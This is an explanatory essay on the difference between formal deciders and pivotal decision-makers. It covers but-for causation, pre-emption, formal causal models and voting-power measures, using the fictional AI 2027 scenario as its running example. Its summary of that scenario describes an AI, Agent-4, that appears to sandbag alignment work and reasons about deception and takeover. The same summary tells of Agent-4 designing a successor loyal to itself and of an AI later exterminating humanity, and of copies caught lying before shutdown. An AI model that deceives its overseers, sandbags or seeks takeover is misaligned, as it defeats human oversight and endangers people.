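# Formal deciders and real difference-makers in the course of AI development

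## Deciding versus making a difference

The person who officially makes a decision is often not the person whose choice changes what happens. A board may approve a project that would have gone ahead without its approval, while an engineer with no authority over the project may stop it by finding a fault. Philosophers, lawyers and social scientists separate the two roles counterfactually, by asking what would have happened if the person had chosen otherwise. This matters in practice in the development of artificial intelligence, because people who hope to influence the technology have to guess whose choices make a difference, and job titles are the easiest thing to go by.

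*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) illustrates most of the difficulties through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems come to outperform its human researchers. By September 2027, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a model called Agent-4, which does much of the company's research and also handles its cybersecurity. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds that adding random noise to copies of it improves their performance on some alignment tasks (work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), almost as if the undisturbed copies were spending effort on doing that work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a good deal of thinking about deception and AI takeover, some of it during tasks that give no reason for it. The company's alignment researchers circulate a memo, and the safety team wants to shelve Agent-4. Management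 hesitates because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind.

In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. After the uproar, the White House expands its contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead, and the CEO proposes extra safety training and monitoring at almost full speed. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The quick fixes fail, Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and in 2030 a later system kills humanity with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. The company cuts the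 shared memory through which the copies coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the copies in contradictory lies, shuts Agent-4 down and starts again with more transparent models. *AI 2027* states its aim as predictive accuracy and recommends neither course.

The ten-member committee is the *formal decider*, the person or body whose vote, signature or order officially settles a matter. A *proximate decision* is the last human choice before an outcome in the chain of events that led to it. The committee's vote is the proximate decision for OpenBrain carrying on with Agent-4 in October, but not for the extinction of 2030. In between, OpenBrain deploys Agent-5, the committee grants it more autonomy, the President passes up a Chinese offer of a pause treaty, and military leaders agree to take humans out of the loop. Early in 2030 the AI obtains permission to expand its factories into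 the areas where people still live. That permission comes closer to the catastrophe than any of the earlier choices, but it is about the least important choice in the story, because by then the machines could have overpowered anyone who refused.

(Lawyers use "proximate cause" for something else: a cause direct enough, or foreseeable enough, for the law to hold a person liable for the result.)

To find out whether an act mattered at all, lawyers start with the *but-for test*, which is whether the outcome would have failed to occur without that act. *Bostock v. Clayton Cty*, a 2020 U.S. Supreme Court ruling on sex discrimination at work, describes the test as "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" and adds that events often have several but-for causes. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the memo, the leak and the vote all pass the test, since without the memo or the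 leak there would probably have been no committee and no slowdown. In the race ending, the vote passes but the leak does not, because OpenBrain would most likely have gone on using Agent-4 even if the whistleblower had kept quiet.

Passing the test doesn't establish much. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* points out, England's defeat of the Spanish Armada probably depended on timber in Scotland and on Henry VIII's obesity, but few people would call either one a cause.

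For choices, the more useful notion is *counterfactual pivotality*. A choice is pivotal if a different choice would have changed the outcome, taking into account how the rest of the situation would have responded. In *Finding fault*, a set of psychological experiments on blame in teams, Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) used the example of a goalkeeper who lets in an easy shot in a match that ends 0–2. The goalkeeper made a mistake, but his team would still have lost if he had saved that shot, so he was not pivotal. (They call this "simple pivotality" and use "counterfactual pivotality" for a graded score.) Other people's responses can determine whether a choice is pivotal. If OpenBrain's CEO had argued for a full stop, some of the other committee members might have followed him and others might have opposed him more firmly. The White House might also have revived its plan to replace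 him, which it had dropped only after employees protested.

### The size of a difference

Nobody knows for certain how other people would respond, so the basic measure is a difference between two probabilities:

difference = P(outcome if the person chooses *a*) − P(outcome if the person chooses *b*)

Researchers in several fields have arrived at some version of this idea. *Group Incentives and Rational Voting* (2011) measures a voter's pivotality as the chance that a party wins if she votes for it, minus the chance that it wins if she abstains. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, based a formal definition of blame on this kind of difference, with two adjustments. They set negative values to zero, because a person who made a harm less likely is not to blame for it. They also reduce blame when preventing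 the harm would have required a sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, Bob's choice made the largest possible difference to whether Tom died, but people usually don't blame him. A measure of leverage should omit both adjustments, because it should show whether a person made an outcome more or less likely, and by how much, even if choosing differently would have required a great sacrifice.

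The following numbers are invented. By the day of the vote, most committee members have made up their minds. If the chair votes to continue, the probability of a race is 90%. If the chair votes to stop, a colleague or two may waver, but the probability is still 85%. The chair's choice therefore changes the probability by 5 percentage points. Some weeks earlier, a junior researcher with no vote notices the odd result with the noise. If she puts it down to chance, the probability of a race is 90%. If she follows it up and documents the evidence, the probability is 60%. Her choice changes the probability by 30 points, six times as much as the chair's.

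A race nearly always follows whether the chair votes for or against one. The 90% figure misleads people because they consider only the votes in favor, which make the chair look powerful.

Voting theory has a precise version of this trap. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* (Häggström, Kalai and Mossel, 2004) uses a quantity called a voter's "effect", which is the probability that a candidate wins given that the voter supported him, minus the probability that he wins given that she opposed him. This looks like the measure above, but it compares occasions when the voter happened to vote one way with occasions when she voted the other way, and those occasions may differ in everything else as well. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (Mossel, 2020) gives an extreme example in which all the voters always vote alike, sometimes for Alice and sometimes for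 Bob. With three or more voters under majority rule, each voter has an effect of 1, the maximum, and zero probability of being pivotal. Similarly, a voter who reads the polls and backs the expected winner has a large effect but no influence in the ordinary sense.

Mossel pairs that voter with an observer who sits with a committee, has no right to vote, and is likely to persuade the members. Her views also match the results and she is never pivotal as a voter, yet most people would call her influential. An analyst cannot distinguish her from the poll-reader using only a record of votes and outcomes, and needs some account of what the committee would have done had she argued the other side. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner provide a formal method for this, a causal model made of equations for how each thing depends on the others. The analyst changes one act, leaves the other equations alone, and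 recomputes everything that depends on it. Writing the equations is the hard part, and for a real committee somebody has to guess them.

### Alternative, outcome and horizon

A claim that someone "made the difference" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies what that person would have done instead, in how much detail to describe the outcome, and how far ahead to look.

The alternative to an act is easy to overlook because it seems obvious. Suppose someone negligently destroys a ship's life preserver, and a sailor later drowns for want of one. Judging whether the destruction made a difference requires deciding what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some unhelpful candidates, including a world in which heavy seas destroy the life preserver instead. For the invented committee chair, the choice of alternative changes the answer fourfold.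 Compared with a vote to stop, the chair's vote to continue adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a race. It adds 20 compared with resigning on the spot and publishing the reasons, which might bring the chance down to 70% (another invented figure). Even in an ordinary election, abstaining moves the margin by one vote and switching sides moves it by two. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an act with every available alternative and take the highest resulting score. That suits blame, where the complaint is that the person could have done better, but it probably overstates leverage, since almost everyone has some drastic option they would never take.

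The difference an agent makes also depends on how the outcome is specified. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, six people will die if an agent leaves a lever alone. If he pulls it, five of them will still die, and the sixth will die with probability 0.2. Leaving the lever alone therefore doesn't change the five people's chance of dying but raises the sixth person's by 0.8, so there is no single answer to how much difference it makes to "the deaths".

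An outcome can also be described in too much detail. The official commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law, suggests asking whether the harm would have occurred exactly as it did without the defendant's conduct. But with enough detail, nearly everything becomes a cause of everything else. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) discusses a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man at the same time, each inflicting a wound that would have killed him. Had any one of them not fired, he would not have died in precisely the way he did, but this doesn't explain why he died at all, which is what the inquest needed to know. Similarly, whoever drafts OpenBrain's press release is pivotal for the exact form the race takes, but not for any aspect of it that people care about.

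A choice may change *when* something happens but not *whether* it happens. A year's delay can matter a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what people do with the year. Anyone who claims that a choice made a difference should specify whether it affected the outcome or only the timing.

How much the vote matters also depends on the time horizon. Over a single day, the committee's vote almost completely determines whether Agent-4 stays in use as before. Over three years it determines much less, because other people can make later decisions. In the slowdown ending, the vote leads to an investigation, which produces the evidence that gets Agent-4 shut down. Had the outside researchers found nothing, the committee's accelerationist faction, which was still strong, might well have got its way. In the race ending, the committee and the President have further chances to stop during the autumn.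 Kokotajlo and colleagues put the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control at December 2027. A later decision could have undone October's only until then. How much the vote changes the world of 2030 therefore depends heavily on how likely people were to reverse it in those two or three months.

### Before the event and after it

Before an event, a decision's pivotality is the probability that it will change the outcome, while afterward it is a fact about whether the decision did. A decision can therefore turn out to be pivotal when that was unlikely, or not pivotal when it was likely.

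In an old American lawsuit, a railway negligently delayed a train, which was later hit by a flood far down the line. The flood would have missed the train had it run on time, so the delay was pivotal in hindsight. Beforehand, though, a late train was presumably no more likely than a punctual one to meet a flood. The junior researcher may end up in the opposite position. When she decided to document the evidence, her decision changed the probability of a race by 30 points. If the committee then votes to race anyway, her report has made no difference to whether the race happens, but she was still right to think that her choice mattered more than the chair's. Anyone deciding what to do next has only the forward-looking probabilities to go on, while historians and courts mostly want to know what made a difference in hindsight.

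Votes show the gap too. *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (2021) takes a committee of three that decides by majority and votes 3–0. Beforehand, each member had some chance of being decisive, because the other two might have split. Afterwards none of them was. The paper goes on to argue that it would be a mistake to infer that none of the three helped to cause the result, which means that contributing to an outcome and being pivotal for it are separate matters. (In the 6–4 vote of *AI 2027*, one defector from the majority would have produced a tie.)

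People seem to mix the two viewpoints when they judge responsibility. Lagnado and colleagues found that a model combining pivotality with criticality, meaning how important a person seems to the outcome before anyone has acted, fits people's judgments well. This may partly explain why formal deciders get so much credit and blame. A committee chair, for example, seems critical before the vote, regardless of what the vote turns out to change.

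Even after the event, it can be impossible to find out whether an act made a difference. In the case of the lost life preserver, a court would have to know whether anyone would have thought of using it, thrown it in time, and thrown it far enough. Courts sometimes settle for the weaker question of whether the harm would have been just as likely without the act. The judgment then involves a probability again, even though it is about the past. Claims about real decisions at AI companies will usually have to take this weaker form, since outsiders rarely learn what the other people involved were prepared to do.

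## Causing something that would have happened anyway

Two people carelessly start fires on opposite sides of a house. The fires reach the house at the same moment and burn it down, though either would have been enough alone. By the but-for test, neither person caused the loss, because the other's fire would have destroyed the house anyway.

The test fails here because there are more causes than the outcome needed. In *overdetermination*, two or more causes are present and fewer would have been enough. In *pre-emption*, one cause produces the outcome and so prevents a backup from producing it. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal concepts, illustrates both with two shooters. If Alice's and Cynthia's bullets pierce Ben's heart at the same time, people might say that both women killed him or that each was a partial cause, but they would hardly say that neither was a cause. If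 Cynthia fires a few seconds earlier and Ben is dead before Alice's bullet arrives, Cynthia alone killed him, even though Alice's bullet would have killed him anyway.

When competitors work toward the same thing at the same time, one of them often causes something that would have happened anyway. Suppose that two AI laboratories, Alder and Birch, are weeks away from finishing systems that can break into computer networks without human help. Alder plans to launch on 1 June and Birch on 22 June. Alder launches on time, and by the end of June the capability is on sale. Whether Alder caused that may depend on what Birch did.

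If Birch brings its own launch forward to 1 June, the case is like that of the two fires.

Birch might instead hear about Alder's plans in May, cancel its launch and move its staff to other work. Philosophers call this *early* pre-emption, because the backup stops before the main process has finished. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the standard example, in which two assassins agree that one of them will shoot a dictator. Both take aim, and B holds his fire when he sees A pull her trigger.

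Birch might instead carry on and launch on 22 June, when customers can already buy the capability from Alder. This is *late* pre-emption, in which the backup keeps going until the main process has produced the outcome. In an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's equally well-aimed rock then passes through the place where the bottle had been.

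In each case, the but-for test implies that Alder's launch was not a cause, because if Alder had not launched, Birch would have, and the capability would still have been on sale by the end of June. This is most clearly a mistake in the cases of pre-emption. People clearly judge that Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, yet the but-for test treats the two the same. By contrast, David Lewis, whose 1973 theory is the starting point for most of this debate, thought that simultaneous causes were a poor test of any theory because people have no clear judgment about them.

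### Describing the outcome more finely

One reply is that the test works if we describe the outcome precisely enough. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later and the pieces would have fallen differently, so that exact shattering depended on her. Similarly, the release of Alder's system on 1 June, at Alder's price and with Alder's safeguards, depended on Alder.

Lewis refused to adopt this as a general policy, because it brings in far too many causes. Suppose a poison kills more slowly and painfully on a full stomach. The time and manner of the victim's death then depend on his having eaten dinner first, so the dinner would count as a cause of his death. Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher, gave a similar example. Rain in December keeps a forest from catching fire in January, and the forest burns in February instead. The February fire, precisely described, depends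 on the rain. Most people would say the rain delayed the fire but had no part in causing it.

The result is even stranger at Alder. Suppose the safety team had insisted on another week of testing, which moved the launch from 25 May to 1 June. Without the team, there would have been no launch on 1 June, so the team counts as one of the causes of the launch it delayed. The example of the police marksmen in the previous section raised the same problem.

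The reply is partly right, because Alder's launch did change *when* the capability went on sale, and three weeks may matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Schaffer and other philosophers treat causation as a relation among four things: *c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**. This lets us say, without multiplying causes, that Alder's launching on 1 June rather than staying out of the market caused the capability to be on sale from 1 June rather than from 22 June. That claim is true and precise, but it doesn't settle whether Alder caused the capability to be on sale by the end of June. This coarser outcome did not depend on Alder at all, yet Alder seems to have brought it about.

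### Lewis's chains, and his second attempt

Lewis's first solution was to look for dependence in steps. One event *causally depends* on another if it would not have happened without the other. Lewis counts an event as a cause if a chain of such steps connects it to the outcome, even if the outcome doesn't directly depend on it.

In the case of the assassins, the middle step is A's bullet in flight. The bullet would not have been there if A had not taken aim. The death depends on the bullet, because B has already decided not to fire by the time it is in the air. To work out what would have happened without the bullet, Lewis holds the past fixed up to that moment and removes only the bullet. He rules out backtracking, which here would mean reasoning that without the bullet, A could not have fired, and so B would have. No similar chain runs from B's taking aim to the death, so A is a cause and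 B is not.

The same method works for Alder when Birch drops out. Alder's managers decide in May to launch, and on 31 May its engineers load the finished system onto the company's servers. The loading depends on the decision, and the sales in June depend on the loading, since Birch's staff are by now busy with something else. But this last step is less secure than it was with the assassins. It is too late for B to act once the bullet is in the air, whereas Birch might be able to revive its launch within a fortnight if Alder's fell through. If Birch could do that, the sales don't depend on the loading, and Alder's decision is no longer a cause, even though Alder did exactly the same things.

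Another problem with chains is that they make every cause of a cause a cause of the final effect. In an example of Hall's, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking allowed the walk to continue, so the boulder caused the hiker to keep walking. By the same reasoning, if a regulator threatens to block Alder's launch, and Alder adds safeguards to satisfy the regulator and then launches, the threat helped to cause the launch. Lewis accepted conclusions of this kind. He thought they seem wrong only because people confuse what boulders generally do with what this boulder did.

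The method does not work at all for late pre-emption. Billy's rock is in the air at the same time as Suzy's, so the shattering doesn't depend on any event along the path of her rock. Likewise, if Birch stays on course for 22 June, the capability would be on the market at the end of the month even without any given step in Alder's preparations. Lewis cautiously suggested comparing the case with a simpler one, in which Suzy throws in exactly the same way but Billy is absent. There the shattering does depend on her throw. The process from her hand to the bottle is the same in both cases, so her throw should count as a cause in both. He called this *quasi-dependence*. Alder's launch also counts as a cause on this test, because in a world without Birch the capability's presence on the market would have depended on it.

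Lewis was not satisfied with quasi-dependence, partly because of an example that bears on anyone with formal authority. A major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers advance. Soldiers obey the higher rank, so they advance because of the major's order and not the sergeant's. Yet the sergeant's shout reaches them just as it would have if he had been alone, so by quasi-dependence it is also a cause. Describing the outcome in finer detail may not help either, because the soldiers could have set off at the same moment and in the same way if the major had kept quiet. The major caused the advance, even though he could not have prevented it by saying nothing.

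In lectures in 1999 Lewis therefore replaced dependence with *influence*. His test varies an event slightly instead of removing it, for example with a lighter rock, an earlier throw or a different order. One event influences another if a range of small changes in whether, when and how the first happens would change whether, when and how the second happens. A cause is an event linked to the outcome by a chain of influence. If Suzy throws slightly earlier, the bottle shatters earlier, while a slightly earlier throw by Billy changes nothing. If the major shouts "Retreat!" instead, the soldiers retreat. If Alder launches two days sooner, or with stricter safeguards, the capability reaches the market two days sooner or in a safer form. Moving Birch's launch by two days doesn't change when the capability arrives.

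This works only if the changes stay small. If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have arrived first, so he has some influence too, and Lewis has to say that such a change is too distant to count. It is hard to say what "too distant" means for Birch, which would have been first if it had launched a little over three weeks earlier. Birch may also have influenced Alder's date, because a company that expects a competitor in three weeks has a reason to hurry. The December rain also influenced the forest fire, and the dinner influenced the death, so the theory counts them as causes again, though Lewis had rejected them when he refused to describe outcomes in fine detail.

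### Sets of conditions that are enough

Lewis started from the idea that an effect needs its cause, while another tradition starts from the idea that a cause is enough for its effect. Wright and Puppe (2016) point out in *Causation* that David Hume gave both definitions in a single passage of 1748 and seems to have thought them equivalent. The but-for test comes from the first idea. John Stuart Mill developed the second in 1843. He observed that a single event is hardly ever enough to produce an effect, so the cause must be a set of conditions that are together enough, with none that could be left out. For example, a fire burns a house down when the timber is dry, there is oxygen and no fire brigade comes.

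The philosopher J. L. Mackie condensed this in 1965 into the *INUS condition*, under which a cause is an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. The northern fire is insufficient because it also needs dry timber. It is a necessary part of the set made up of northern fire, dry timber and no fire brigade, because dry timber and the absence of a fire brigade would not destroy the house by themselves. The whole set is sufficient but unnecessary, because a similar set with the southern fire would also have destroyed the house. The northern fire therefore meets the INUS condition, and the southern fire does for the same reasons. If both laboratories launch on 1 June, both launches meet it too.

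A closely related legal rule is the *NESS test*, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré first described it, and Richard Wright worked it out in detail from 1985 on. An act is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that all occurred and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without the act. The act only has to be necessary *to the set*, so it doesn't matter if a second sufficient set was also present. Wright and Puppe regard the but-for test as a special case that gives correct results only when there are no surplus causes. In *Causation and the Law*, Fumerton and Kress (2001) reported that most scholars considered Wright's version an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. In *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, Wright (2021) said that academics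 generally accepted the test and that courts increasingly did once they knew of it, though he was assessing his own theory.

Pre-emption makes it hard to say which conditions are sufficient for an outcome. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern 2014) uses an example of Wright's in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison can work. The poisoned tea and Pamela's drinking it look sufficient for her death, and they would not be sufficient without the poison, so Claire seems to be a cause as well as David. Wright answers that a sufficient set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect. She wasn't, so the full set never occurred.

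Halpern replies that the set is sufficient without the extra condition, because Pamela ends up dead whether or not she is alive when the poison takes effect. He also asks where the list of conditions would stop. If some people are immune to the poison, the set would have to include the fact that Pamela isn't, and if an antidote exists, the fact that nobody gave her any.

The same difficulty arises with Birch's launch on 22 June. Together with a working system and willing customers, that launch guarantees that the capability is on sale by the end of the month, so Birch seems to pass the test. To exclude Birch, one has to require that the capability was not yet on the market when it launched. This requirement gives the right answer, but it narrows "sufficient for the outcome" to something like "sufficient to bring the outcome about by this route". To apply that standard, one must already know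 a good deal about which route produced the outcome.

### Writing the case as equations

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, tried to remove this vagueness with causal models, the sets of equations described in the previous section. For the version in which Birch launches late, let *A* mean that Alder launches and *B* that Birch launches. Let *A-first* and *B-first* mean that the company's launch is the one that brings the capability to market, and let *S* mean that the capability is on sale by the end of June. Each variable is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The equations are:

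- *A-first* = *A*
- *B-first* = *B* and not *A-first*
- *S* = *A-first* or *B-first*

On 30 June the values are *A* = 1, *B* = 1, *A-first* = 1, *B-first* = 0 and *S* = 1. The definition that Halpern sets out has three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some way of setting the variables that lie off the path from cause to outcome under which the outcome depends on the cause. Under that same setting, the outcome must still occur when the cause is present, even if the analyst puts any of the variables on the path back to their actual values.
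3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Suzy's throw can be a cause of the shattering, but "Suzy threw and sneezed" can't.

Alder's launch and the sales both happened, and a single launch has no superfluous parts, so only the second condition remains to be checked. If we set *B* to 0, so that Birch does not launch, *S* is 1 if Alder launches and 0 if it doesn't. When Alder launches, *S* stays 1 even if we restore *A-first* and *B-first* to their actual values, so Alder's launch is a cause of the sales.

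Birch does not meet the second condition. When *A* is set to 0, *S* seems to depend on *B*, but the condition also requires the outcome to still occur when the analyst restores the actual values along Birch's path. *B-first* was actually 0, because Birch's launch did not bring the capability to market. With *A* at 0 and *B-first* restored to 0, *S* is 0 even though Birch launches. Billy fails the condition for much the same reason, because his rock never hit the bottle.

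The method also handles the other versions, using different equations. If Birch launches only when Alder doesn't, Alder's launch is a cause and Birch's abandoned plan is not. If both launch on the same day, *S* is *A* or *B*, and both launches are causes.

Using that last equation for the late launch would leave out *A-first* and *B-first*, and Birch would wrongly count as a cause alongside Alder. Halpern concludes that a model must include some variable whose value depends on which candidate actually caused the outcome. In a murder trial this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body, and for the two laboratories it might be sales records from early June. Chockler (2016) notes in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that whether one thing causes another under this definition depends partly on the model. Halpern considers that an advantage, since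 people who disagree about a cause can then argue about which model fits the facts.

Whether an act counts as a cause can also depend on which options other people have in the causal model. In an example of Wright's, one defendant discharges 15 units of waste and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause an injury. If the first defendant can release only 15 units or none, the second defendant's 13 units are not a cause, because they are too few alone and unnecessary on top of 15. If the first defendant can release any amount, the same 13 units are a cause, because they would have been necessary for the injury if the first defendant had released only 4.

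Chockler reports that Halpern later revised the definition so that the analyst may hold variables only at the values they actually had. The revised definition still gives the right answer in Alder's late-June case, with *B-first* held at 0. But when both companies launch on the same day, neither launch alone is now a cause, because the other launch, held at its actual value, keeps the capability on sale. Only the two launches together count as a cause. The versions of the theory therefore disagree about the kind of case that Lewis thought too unclear to test a theory.

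Equations alone cannot settle every case. In one example, an assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway, and the intended victim survives. The equations have the same form as those for a fire with two causes, each sufficient on its own, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival even though there was no poison. A laboratory's filter against an attack that nobody attempts would get the same undeserved credit. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock therefore added a ranking of situations by how normal they are, and restricted the test to alternatives at least as normal as what happened.

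The ranking also affects whose inaction counts as a cause. Suppose any of the 100 doctors in a hospital could have treated Billy, and none did. With the ranking, the doctor assigned to him caused him to stay ill and the other 99 did not, because an assigned doctor normally treats the patient. A formal role can therefore make someone a cause even if many people without the role could have intervened just as effectively. Halpern concedes that the ranking gives the analyst a great deal of freedom, since a suitable one can make any causal claim false.

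### Being a cause without having control

These repairs all find the cause by setting the backup aside. In Lewis's chain, the backup has already dropped out by the time of the middle step, and for quasi-dependence one imagines a world in which it never existed. The NESS test uses a set of conditions that leaves it out. In the Halpern-Pearl definition, the analyst switches it off or keeps it from taking effect. Setting the backup aside is reasonable for finding what produced the outcome, but to find out whether a person could have changed the outcome, one has to restore the backup and let it respond.

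Alder's chief executive, who signed the launch order, is therefore a full cause of the capability being on sale by the end of June. But if Birch was certain to launch on 22 June, she had no power over whether it would be on sale by then. She did have power over whether it went on sale three weeks earlier, and over the safeguards on the first system to reach customers. A deputy who would have signed in her place would be another backup, in addition to Birch's launch.

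Real backups are rarely certain. If Birch had, say, an 80% chance of launching by the end of June, then by the measure in the previous section the chief executive's decision added 20 percentage points to the probability of the outcome. Alder's launch brought the capability to market whatever Birch's chance was, but she could have achieved much more by refusing if that chance was 10% than if it was 80%. Historians face the same uncertainty about the First World War, because they can't be sure that another crisis would have started it.

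The law mostly holds people answerable for what they cause, whether or not they could have changed it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on causation in the law reports that Anglo-American courts hold two wrongdoers liable if each did enough to cause the harm. If one cause pre-empts another, only the person behind the pre-empting cause is liable. Courts apply these rules even though they officially use the but-for test, which counts an act as a cause only if the harm would not have happened without it. Under that test alone, two wrongdoers who each did enough to cause a harm could both escape liability by pointing to the other.

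The pattern is different when people fail to act. Suppose that stopping a dangerous launch requires warnings from both a company's safety lead and an outside evaluator, and neither speaks up. Either person's silence was enough to let the launch go ahead, so neither could have stopped it by speaking up alone. According to the same article, courts usually hold neither liable in such cases, even if both had a duty to act.

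Being a cause also doesn't settle what a person owes. Wright and Puppe treat causation and legal responsibility as separate questions, and they describe a "no worse off" limit on responsibility when an injury would almost certainly have happened anyway through conditions for which nobody is responsible. The encyclopedia's account seems harsher, since it says courts almost always impose liability when the other sufficient cause was a natural event such as an avalanche. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern note that moral judgments also need to consider intentions and alternative actions, which they deliberately left out of their formal definitions. A chief executive who launched to make money and one who launched because she believed her safeguards were better than Birch's would be causes in the same sense.

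An outcome can also depend on someone whom many people wouldn't call a cause. If a gardener fails to water someone's flowers and they die, many people would name only the gardener as a cause. But the flowers would also have lived if the Queen had watered them, so their death depended on her omission as much as on his. Naming only the gardener makes sense if people want to know who neglected a duty. Someone who wanted to save the flowers would need to know who could water them, and that includes anyone with a watering can.

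Sometimes no one can change an outcome alone. If neither Alder nor Birch had launched, and no third company was close behind, the capability would not have been on sale by the end of June. Neither company could have prevented the sale by itself, but the two could have done so by agreeing not to launch.

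## What one vote contributes to a committee decision

Members of a committee can be in the same position as Alder and Birch. When seven people vote for a motion that needs six votes, all seven help to pass it, but none could have stopped it alone. The same may be true of the six members of OpenBrain's Oversight Committee who vote to keep using Agent-4, depending on the committee's voting rule, which *AI 2027* doesn't give.

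The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, so at least two members vote differently in one ending than in the other. If only one of the six had changed sides, the vote would have been 5–5, and Kokotajlo and colleagues don't specify what happens after a tie. (They don't give the size of the committee either. Ten is the sum of the votes, on the assumption that nobody abstained.)

Suppose stopping Agent-4 takes a majority, so a tie leaves it in use. In the race ending, none of the six in the majority was pivotal, because Agent-4 would have stayed in use even if one of them had switched. In the slowdown ending, each of the six who voted to slow down was pivotal, because one switch would have kept Agent-4 running. If continuing takes a majority instead, so a tie stops Agent-4, each of the six was pivotal in the race ending and none was in the slowdown ending.

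Many committees let the chair break ties. If the chair is one of the six who vote to continue in the race ending, only the chair is pivotal. If one of the other five switched, the vote would tie and the chair would break the tie in favor of continuing. If the chair switched, the vote would also tie, but the chair would break it the other way. If the chair is one of the four dissenters, each of the six is pivotal, because a switch by any of them would create a tie that the chair would break against continuing.

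Chockler and Halpern proposed the *degree of responsibility* to measure how close a voter is to being pivotal. An act that did not cause the outcome, by the Halpern-Pearl definition, has degree 0. A cause has degree 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the act. When a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch, making the vote 6–5, before any one supporter's vote decides the election, so each supporter's degree is 1/6. When the candidate wins 6–5, k is 0 and each supporter's degree is 1. A 1001–0 win gives each supporter a degree of 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has degree 0.

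For each of the six members on the winning side in *AI 2027*, the degrees are:

| | A tie leaves Agent-4 in use | A tie stops Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Race ending | 1/2 | 1 |
| Slowdown ending | 1 | 1/2 |

A degree of 1/2 means that one other member would have had to switch before this member's vote could change the result, not that the vote had a 50% chance of changing it. The measure does not include how likely that switch was, so a colleague who hesitated until the last minute counts the same as one who would never have switched.

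### The chance of casting the deciding vote

To know how much power she has before a vote, a committee member needs the probability that her vote will be pivotal, meaning that it will determine the outcome. If her vote doesn't affect how the others vote, this probability equals the general measure of leverage, which is the probability that the proposal passes if she votes for it minus the probability that it passes if she votes against it.

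In 1965 the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed a way to calculate how much one vote contributes to a committee's decision. The mathematician Lionel Penrose had published much the same idea in 1946. Banzhaf's measure treats every combination of the other members' votes as equally likely and counts the share of combinations in which one member's vote decides the result. He used it to criticize the county board of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, with 16 needed to pass a measure. Any two of the three largest members could pass a measure together, and nothing could pass without two of them, so the other three members' votes could never change a result.

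In a committee of ten where continuing takes six votes, a member is pivotal when exactly five of the other nine vote to continue. If each of them does so independently with probability *p*, the chance is:

P(pivotal) = 126 × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁴

There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine. If each of the nine other members votes by coin toss, *p* is 0.5, and the chance that exactly five vote to continue is 126/512, or about 25%. If each has an 80% chance of voting to continue, that chance falls to about 6.6%.

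These figures assume that a tie stops the AI. If a tie leaves it in use, a member is pivotal when exactly four of the other nine vote to continue. Banzhaf's coin-toss figure is still 126/512. But if a member knows that each colleague is 80% likely to vote to continue, her chance of being pivotal is only about 1.7%, because so few votes to continue would be rare. That is about a quarter of her chance when a tie stops the AI.

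Members' votes also tend to move together, because they read the same memo and hear the same briefing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new test result is equally likely to be reassuring or alarming, and that each member has an 80% chance of voting to continue if it is reassuring and a 20% chance if it is alarming. Before the result is known, each member is equally likely to vote either way. But the chance that any given member is pivotal is only about 4%, under either tie rule, because the committee will probably lean heavily one way or the other.

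The same kind of calculation can estimate the influence of people without a vote, such as the worried researchers who brief the whole committee. Suppose a tie leaves Agent-4 in use and, again using invented figures, a good briefing lowers each member's probability of voting to continue from 80% to 60%. The probability that Agent-4 stays in use then falls from about 99% to 83%. That drop of 16 percentage points is roughly ten times the effect of one vote in the same committee without the briefing. A briefing that persuades only one member has a much smaller effect.

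Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published a different measure in 1954. In it, members join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the pivotal member is the one whose arrival gives the coalition enough votes to win. A member's share is the fraction of all orders in which they are pivotal. If six votes are needed, the sixth person to join is always pivotal. Each of the ten members is sixth in one-tenth of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/10.

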